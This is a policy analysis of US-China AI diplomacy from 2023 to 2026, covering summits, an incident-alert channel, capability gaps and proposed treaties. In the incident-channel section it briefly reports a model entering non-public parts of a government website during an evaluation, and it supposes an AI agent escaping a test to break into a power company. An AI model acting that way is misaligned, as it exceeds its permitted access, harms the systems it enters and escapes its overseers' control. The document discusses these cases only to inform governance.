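# Can the United States and China reach an agreement on AI by the end of 2029?

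## What an AI agreement could be, and what the next three years hold

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of talks between the United States and China in 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and at the White House in September, according to *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington research institute. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the first two meetings produced several trade arrangements and an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks. Some people who want the two governments to go further would be content with a reliable line for them to warn each other of accidents, while others want a halt to building more powerful systems.

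### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is an example as of December 2026.

Training and running such models takes compute, or computing power, which is measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. It estimates that the Chinese company Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many, to train Qwen3-Max, released that September. Epoch AI labels both figures speculative. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China's shortage of compute is partly due to US export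 controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chan (2026) dates the main rules on AI chips to October 2022 and 2023.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training, so anyone can run and alter it. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Such models matter to an agreement because nobody can recall the copies. They also cross borders freely. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese ones already in wide use across the American economy.

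Verification is how one side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, but the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. An American official who speaks of cooperation on SI may therefore mean only ordinary AI such as chatbots, so readers have to check which meaning applies in each document.

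### Why these two countries, and how far apart they are

According to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. (Its table credits Google's Gemini models jointly to the United States and Britain.) China comes second, and other countries barely figure. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, put the count at 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. A chart on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' page *MiniMax-M4* compares 18 developers, of which nine are American, eight are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. The American and Chinese governments thus have jurisdiction over nearly all the relevant companies. If either stays out of an agreement on frontier models, the agreement will not bind close competitors of the companies it covers.

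In the latest measurement, on December 8, 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and MiniMax-M4 scored 47. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places. The gap had been 4 points in January, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

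Much of that growth came from a change in how the index is calculated. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests and for the first time based most of the index on private questions or withheld answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading Chinese model, trailed the top model by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. The gap grew by another 6 points afterwards, as new American releases raised the top score from 58 to 65 while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. The new version is probably the better measure because private questions are harder to train for, but January's gap of 4 points and December's gap of 18 are not directly comparable.

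American models also lead in Chinese testing, so their lead is not an artifact of American tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published its December ranking on the 9th. Two American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, came first and second. The only Chinese model in the top ten was MiniMax-M4, in tenth place, according to the technology site ITHome (IT之家) in *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026).

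Other measures show the two countries almost level. On the website Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In the week of November 16 to 22, the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, stood at 1527 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, at 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. The Stanford report put the gap at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, a record low. Arena's 39 points are 2.6 percent of the leader's rating. The closeness of that number to both figures suggests that they may also come from Arena, as the percentage in an earlier edition of the Stanford report did. These ratings have no true zero, so a gap expressed as a percentage of a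 rating is a very poor measure of the difference in ability.

The gap between Chinese and American models also depends a good deal on the kind of task. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the leading American models at front-end coding in Arena's tests, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later, the British and American government institutes published a joint test of the same model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Chinese models come close on short answers judged by people but fall well behind on long tasks with checkable results, which bear more directly on military and security risk.

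For diplomacy, it is most useful to measure an AI lead in months, because each side can then see how long an advantage would last if the other kept developing AI. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, trailed the leading American models by about eight months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. But it also calculated that the best open-weight models from any country had lagged closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

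Estimates like these vary partly because companies release models at intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, explains that a new Chinese model rarely matches an older American model's score exactly. Measuring the gap from the last American model below that score overstates it, while measuring from the first one above understates it. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. All of these methods cover only released models. The most recent official figure in months is still CAISI's eight, now half a year old, because there is no agreed way to convert December's 18 points into months. Those points suggest that the lead has grown since the summer.

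### Three kinds of agreement

A communication agreement obliges the two sides only to talk or to alert each other. One example is the incident channel, which the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up for alerts about serious AI incidents.

A conduct agreement sets rules for how governments or companies use or safeguard AI, without capping its development. In November 2024, for example, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not limit which models either country could build.

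A limits agreement caps, slows or halts the development of more capable AI. The United States and China have no such agreement. One example would be a promise by each country that no company on its soil will train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations.

Some proposals are close to the line between conduct and limits. A rule that developers must test their models for dangerous abilities before release is a rule about conduct. If it also requires a developer to stop training when a model fails, it counts as a limit because it can halt development. Governments can put proposals from any of the three categories into a binding text or a political commitment, which is a promise that is not legally binding.

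Whether an agreement is feasible depends on which of the three kinds it is, because they require very different things of the parties. A communication agreement requires almost nothing of either side. Neither has to give up a capability or let in an inspector, and two leaders can settle it at one meeting, as Trump and Xi have shown.

Conduct agreements vary more. The promise on nuclear weapons is hard to check, since neither country will open its command system to the other, but each has its own reasons not to hand a launch decision to software. A promise to stop publishing the weights of dangerous models would require China to give up far more than the United States. American companies already keep most of their best models closed, while Chinese companies have won users abroad by giving theirs away, a practice the House Homeland Security Committee regards as deliberate state strategy.

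A limits agreement would require both countries to give up some of what they are competing for, so the size of the American lead matters. If both accepted a ceiling at the level of today's best American model, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue for some months until they caught up. If each side instead froze where it stands, China would be accepting second place for as long as the agreement lasted. The choice between these terms will seem minor to a negotiator who believes the gap is 3 percent, but not to one who believes it is 18 points. Each side would also want verification before it stopped, because a rival that continued in secret could gain a great deal. The agreement of September 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether the two countries could agree on a cap.

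### The calendar to the end of 2029

The period for judging feasibility here is the three-year window, December 2026 to December 2029. Several political dates fall inside it.

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| December 14–15, 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Trump and Xi could meet for the fourth time in a year |
| January 3, 2027 | New US Congress | Democrats take control of both houses |
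| January 10, 2027 | End of the US-China trade truce | The two governments must extend it, replace it or let it lapse |
| Autumn 2027 (expected) | 21st congress of the Chinese Communist Party | The party chooses its leadership for the next five years |
| January 2028 | Presidential election in Taiwan | The winner takes office on May 20, 2028 |
| November 7, 2028 | US presidential and congressional elections | Trump cannot run again |
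| January 20, 2029 | A new US president takes office | Eleven months of the window remain |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The Constitution fixes the start of the new Congress and of the new presidency, and federal law fixes election day. The party congress meets every five years, most recently in October 2022, and the leadership usually announces the exact day only weeks ahead. Taiwan elects a president every four years and last did so on January 13, 2024. The truce date is the easiest to move, since Trump and Xi have already extended the truce once this year.

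The first month of the window is crowded, and AI may not come first. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng in November that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. Deadline pressure eases after January 10 until the party congress, giving officials most of 2027 to work. The schedule is tighter in 2028, which opens with the vote in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and Washington arms, and ends with an American election.

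The three-year horizon is a choice; nothing in law or diplomacy requires it. Its main merit is that it extends beyond the current American administration. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would be no problem between the countries "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump will be in office for about 25 of the 36 months. An agreement that rests on the two men's rapport could come quickly and then lapse in 2029, and a horizon of one or two years would miss the lapse.

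No one can predict the technology over a much longer horizon. Three years is already about five times the average Chinese lag, long enough for the lead to shrink, grow or change hands more than once. A single release can shift it considerably. MiniMax's M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while its previous model, M3, scored 19, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). If negotiators start work on a cap in 2027, the country with the most to lose from it could be different from the one they had assumed by the time they have a text.

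## Taking stock of the talks so far

Since November 2023, five summits between Xi and an American president have led to official statements on AI. Delegations have also met separately to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Each time, the two governments issued their own accounts instead of signing a joint text on AI, so readers have to compare them to find out what both sides accept.

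### The meetings under Biden

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. The White House said both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. Beijing listed an AI dialogue among the results of the summit, and the two governments took six months to convene it.

The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Afterwards the Americans said they had compared approaches to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance.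 The two sides set no date for a second session. More than two years later, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, still counted Geneva as the last official dialogue on AI.

The usual American explanation for the failure, that the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, is a little too simple. Policy officials led the American team, and the Chinese team included people from technical ministries. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency all took part in supporting roles. Still, the foreign ministry was in charge, and it had not come mainly to discuss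 how to test AI models.

The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to its earlier climate talks with Washington, which were partly technical and partly a way to steady the whole relationship. The United States wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks, and had announced in advance that it would not negotiate over export controls, which it had tightened seven months earlier. China therefore had little to gain from a purely technical exchange, in which its officials would have explained their AI safety work to a government restricting China's access to chips. This conflict probably did more damage than the choice of delegates, because either government could have sent different people to a second session within weeks, but neither had a reason to change its position on chips.

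The next result came on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office, when he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point in nearly the same words. They also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI. They did not define "control" or announce a body to follow up.

### New leaders for the talks

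Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. According to a Fudan University analysis, the Wall Street Journal had reported a week earlier that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made almost the same promise at Woodside. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) points out that the two sides signed nothing on AI.

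Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. Quartz (2026) reported that by late July the two sides had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One of its sources said that China needed another month to decide which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks. If so, China was now asking for the kind of meeting that the Americans say they wanted in Geneva.

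The first session took place in New York on September 20, about eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations. AI was one item in a round of trade talks. The official report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI only in its last sentence, despite the headline. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The only concrete proposal made public came from the United States. Bessent said it had suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*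 (2026).

The talks have therefore moved from security officials and diplomats to the people who negotiate tariffs. One advantage is that Bessent and He are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and they see each other regularly. Another is that the arrangement is closer to what China wanted in 2024, because AI is now one part of a broader effort to stabilize relations.

Running AI talks alongside trade talks also has drawbacks. Neither the US Treasury nor He's trade team tests AI models or commands troops. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' approval yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. The paper accepts that distrust and rivalry are the deeper obstacles, but argues that fragmented bureaucracies explain why even moments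 of political will may produce no results. The problem is especially acute on the American side, where much of the senior staff changes with each administration. The AI talks could also stop when the trade talks do.

### The Washington texts

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But over the next two days, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

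| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts are the same in substance, and the obvious difference is the name of the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government used "AI" throughout its own version the next day, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

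For now this is mostly a matter of style, but it could become important if a future administration took "super intelligence" in its usual sense. If criminals used an older open-weight model to attack a hospital, for example, that would clearly be an AI incident, but an American official could argue that it was not an SI incident and so the channel did not apply.

In Washington the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither announcement includes a commitment to a similar document for the AI channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms looked like an attempt to make stability outlast the leaders' personal relationship. That is plausible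 for the military memorandum, but the AI channel is still based on a sentence in each government's statement.

### What the incident channel lacks

The channel has no published threshold for alerts. The day after the White House announcement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In September, Bessent described the scope as incidents related to national security, but by November he described it as any serious incident involving a government's own SI models.

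Whether a country reports an incident could depend on the wording, as a recent case shows. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The model acted in a way its developer had not intended, but it did no known harm and did not affect China, so Washington could reasonably decide either way about telling Beijing. Open-weight models raise a different problem, because if someone in a third country runs a modified Chinese model and loses control of it, Beijing may not know about the incident, and it is not obvious that China would still be responsible for reporting it.

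EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found nothing in public statements about who would operate the channel or what a government should do after an alert. An alert about a model spreading through computer networks would be useful only if someone at the other end could understand it and reach decision-makers within hours, which a trade official's office is not set up to do.

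The channel also doesn't require either country to respond. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a technical event could look like an attack unless the two countries agree on when to notify each other and how to react, EconoTimes reported. For example, if an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers. Washington might send an alert saying that it was an accident, but Beijing would have no agreed way to ask for logs or confirm that the company had shut the agent down.

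China has left American calls unanswered before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries already had a direct telephone link.

These gaps reflect haste at least as much as disagreement. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. It says they should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. The last item goes further than anything Bessent has said in public.

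In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither topic. Both sides' agendas included incident alerts, so rules for the alert channel were the most natural topic for the November session.

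### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, where both were attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips, so the dispute that had soured the Geneva talks remained unresolved. The Chinese account and two American ones differ on what the leaders agreed about AI.

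In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi addresses AI in one sentence, saying the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI security risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two sides. It reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account contains nothing about military decisions.

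Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The remark is evidence of goodwill but little else, because two leaders can easily agree on guardrails that neither has described.

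Bessent gave the most specific account. After his return, he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans "involved" whenever SI makes a military decision of any kind. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent also put the agreement in narrower terms, saying that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would react too slowly. Unlike a rule about any military decision, a rule about major operations would not forbid this. "Involved" is also weaker than "control" in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a list of targets in the morning has been involved in every strike that a machine carries out that day.

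Xi may have agreed to something like this. He had accepted the narrower promise on nuclear weapons in Lima, his sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's version, and leaders often say things in private that their governments leave out of the official account. But Xi's sentence is about AI as a whole and may refer to the danger of systems escaping their developers' control, which is a different problem from autonomous weapons. Both governments published the Lima promise, whereas the military understanding after Shenzhen rested on an American official's word. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A negotiator should not treat it as settled until China confirms it.

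### The November session and Miami

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the session as set for November. The caption accompanied Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

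The two sides may have met quietly, they may have let the date slip as they did in the summer, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Before the summit, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times. A missed date would be a bad sign but not a decisive one, since the New York session also came more than two months after Bessent's original timetable ended.

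Trump and Xi may meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. The known business is trade. AsiaOne reported that the two governments still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side and decide what to do about the trade truce. Neither has publicly named an AI item for the meeting. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua. The plan could include rules for the incident channel, but neither the plan nor the channel has a public draft.

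### What kinds of agreement these are

| Meeting | Result on AI | Kind of agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Promise of government talks | Communication | One session, in Geneva |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate statements only | None | No second session |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Conduct | No public steps to put it into practice |
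| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise of government talks | Communication | One session, in New York |
| New York, September 2026 | American proposal for incident alerts | None | Adopted in outline in Washington |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Communication | November session unclear; no published rules for the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Conduct, if China confirms it | No public explanation from either side |
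| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", by Trump's account | Too vague to class | No public definition |

None of these results is a limits agreement, and neither government has said publicly that it proposed one at any of these meetings. All of them are political commitments at most. The communication agreements overlap a good deal. The two governments have promised three times in three years to talk about AI, and the first two promises each led to one session. The incident channel is the only new element since Woodside, apart from the military promises.

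Both conduct results concern armed forces, so neither covers commercial AI development. Trump's guardrails could cover it, depending on what they turn out to be. If the two sides only compare methods for testing models, as Bessent suggested before the summit, the result will be another communication agreement. It would be a conduct agreement only if it required such tests.

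## Choosing what to agree on

The two governments have settled little about what a further AI agreement should cover, apart from incident alerts. Officials and outside experts have suggested subjects ranging from warnings after an accident to a halt on building superintelligence. A subject is harder to agree on when each side has to give up more of what it is competing for, or has to trust the other more without verification.

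### Incident alerts and military decisions

Incident alerts are the easiest subject because the two governments have already agreed to them in outline. Alerts would let each government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. They would also cause some embarrassment and reveal capabilities, since an honest report of how a model escaped from a test shows the other side what the model can do. The channel is worth having even without verification, because a government that hides an incident leaves the other no worse off than before, unless the other has begun to treat silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

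An agreement on alerts can also be limited in scope. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) endorsed a suggestion by Kyle Chan of Brookings that the two countries share limited information about misuse and safety incidents. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would go further and have them define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, military escalation and the theft of models. That would be a conduct agreement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think it is too much to expect from the next phase of talks.

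Each side gives up almost nothing by keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and each gains some assurance that the other's software will not start a nuclear war. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither leader's restraint in Lima depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Because each country already wanted this restraint, the promise needed no inspectors and is poor evidence that either would accept a restraint it did not want.

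Other military decisions are harder to agree on. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire sees no other military field in which the two countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. That may well be right, even though Bessent's account of Shenzhen seems to contradict it, because a rule that a human must be involved in launching a major operation would still let both armies use AI to find targets, steer drones and plan attacks. A stricter rule, such as human approval of every strike, would slow commanders down, and neither side could check the other's compliance without seeing its command software.

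### Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals

An epidemic that began with a terrorist's AI-designed pathogen would spread across borders, and a cyberattack could also hurt countries that were not its target. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that an attack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects like those of the COVID pandemic. Even McGuire, who expects little good faith from Beijing, accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous abilities.

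What each side gives up depends on the measure. Neither side would give up much by requiring models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and there is room for improvement. In one evaluation, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it. To keep a dangerous ability from criminals, a government would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that have it, and most of that burden would fall on Chinese companies.

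MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to ask for this. They expect Beijing to see it as a covert way to hold back Chinese industry, and they note that the Trump administration itself encourages open models. They would prefer joint work on making such models harder to misuse, which they call an unsolved technical problem. Their approach would avoid a quarrel, but it would leave the largest gap open until someone solves that problem.

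Both governments might accept a narrower rule that lets developers publish a model's weights only after the model passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. American officials could check Chinese compliance by downloading the models and testing them, as CAISI already does. Chinese officials would find it harder to check closed American models, which they could test only as far as the companies let them.

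China would probably want something in return, such as access to American models that find flaws in software. Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown vulnerabilities, and shared the model with selected organizations so they could repair their systems. The program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in the United States, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep it off the agenda.

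### Testing models and guarding them against theft

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued for talks on AI testing the day before Trump and Xi met in May. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) compares such tests to crash tests for cars, though methods for testing AI are still immature and mostly unstandardized. He proposes that the two sides compare how they organize red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. They would not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. American companies would help officials judge what was safe to disclose.

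If the two countries exchanged testing methods, China would learn from the companies with the most capable models. The United States would benefit from better testing of Chinese models, which many American businesses already use. The main drawback is that a developer who knows a test well can train a model to pass it. An exchange of methods needs no verification and is easier to arrange than a rule against publishing dangerous models. A duty to run the tests before release would be much harder to arrange, because each government would need to know that the other's companies had run them honestly and acted on the results.

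Singer thinks the talks have a better chance than in 2024 because China now invests more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the lab's results as similar to his company's. Researchers in the two countries therefore seem able to agree on what to measure, but Beijing might not let a Chinese company tell Americans that its model had failed a test.

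Security of model weights would fit well with an agreement on testing, since a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. Both countries would gain if criminals could not steal the other's best models. But Washington worries most about theft by China. McGuire accuses Beijing of a campaign that includes chip smuggling and "distillation attacks", in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A promise to guard weights against third parties would not address that complaint. The two countries could address it by promising not to steal from each other, but such a promise would be hard to believe. Barack Obama and Xi made one in 2015 about hacking for trade secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

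Inspections would also be awkward, because an inspector who examined a company's defenses would learn how to get past them. China also has less to protect, because its companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Probably the most the two governments could do is each announce a minimum security standard for their own companies.

### Exchange or negotiation

American experts who favor talks disagree about whether the two sides should bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander argue against it. Under their plan, technical officials would meet regularly to compare risks and safeguards, and neither government would make its steps conditional on the other's. Their first topics would be cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines and restrictions on releases might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

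The plan requires little of either side and includes no deal that either could violate. But China may see little reason to take part, as in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander propose sending senior officials together with experts, which would improve the talks but not give Beijing a larger stake in them. The talks would probably produce a communication agreement, perhaps with an occasional joint statement about something both countries already do.

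McGuire also wants narrow talks, but only alongside "maximum pressure". He thinks Beijing uses AI dialogues to seek technology and sees limits on AI as arms control that protects the stronger power. In his view, it will accept no real constraint while it hopes to catch up. He would close every gap in export controls to widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four months. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones. He argues that China would keep its word because superior American AI could catch it cheating.

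The timetable is a problem for this plan. If tighter controls cut China's rate of progress to half the American rate, the American lead would grow by one month every two months. From eight months today, it would reach eighteen months in August 2028 and twenty-four in August 2029, four months before the three-year window closes. The United States would also have less reason to limit itself once it was two years ahead. McGuire calls any agreement today impossible to verify, but relies on American detection to enforce a later one and doesn't explain how that detection would work.

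His historical argument is stronger. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after earlier talks had achieved nothing of substance. China's leaders have had no comparable scare. The incident channel suggests that rivals can agree on a hotline without such a scare, even while export controls remain in place. But neither country has yet accepted anything like a test ban for AI.

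Singer stands between these positions. He wants the talks to produce guardrails against misuse but rejects any "chips for safety" trade and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. All of these American writers would keep export controls out of the AI talks, which suits Washington better than Beijing.

### Treaties that would limit development

Other proposals start with limits on AI development. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post called on Trump and Xi to sign a conditional treaty, which would restrict development only if models came close to posing a global threat. An international network of AI safety institutes, with China as a member, would decide when that had happened. Governments would enforce the decision by controlling access to compute, under equal terms for both countries instead of American export controls.

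The article gives two reasons for the condition. Each country may fear that regulating alone would give the other an advantage, and a treaty would bind both. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and a conditional treaty would impose little burden if the danger turned out to be far off. That makes it easier to sign than an immediate cap. China would also gain a say over rules that the United States now sets alone.

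The trigger is hard to choose. Suppose that in 2025 the two countries had chosen the ability to find serious unknown flaws in widely used software. Claude Mythos would have met that condition in April 2026, when China trailed by about eight months. As with any fixed ceiling, an American company would have had to stop first, and in this case a body that included Chinese officials would have made the ruling. An American president would have been under great pressure to deny that the trigger had been met.

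The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to escape human control, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would impose limits without waiting for a trigger. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods would otherwise let developers do more with the same compute. People could keep using existing AI. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3-Max took 15 times the permitted compute and Grok 4 about 500 times, so the treaty would stop frontier training in both countries.

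If the institute is right about the danger, both countries would gain more from this draft than from any of the milder proposals, because each would avoid a disaster that the other could cause. But each would also have to give up the largest economic and military prize in the competition and accept extensive inspection. A bare promise never to build superintelligence would be far easier to sign, but it would do very little, since each government could keep saying that its next model fell short of the definition.

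### How to measure a limit

In late 2026, two American companies showed how hard it is to define a limit, even among developers who want one. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown to give risk prevention time to catch up with capabilities. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use that measure to inform shared safety standards.

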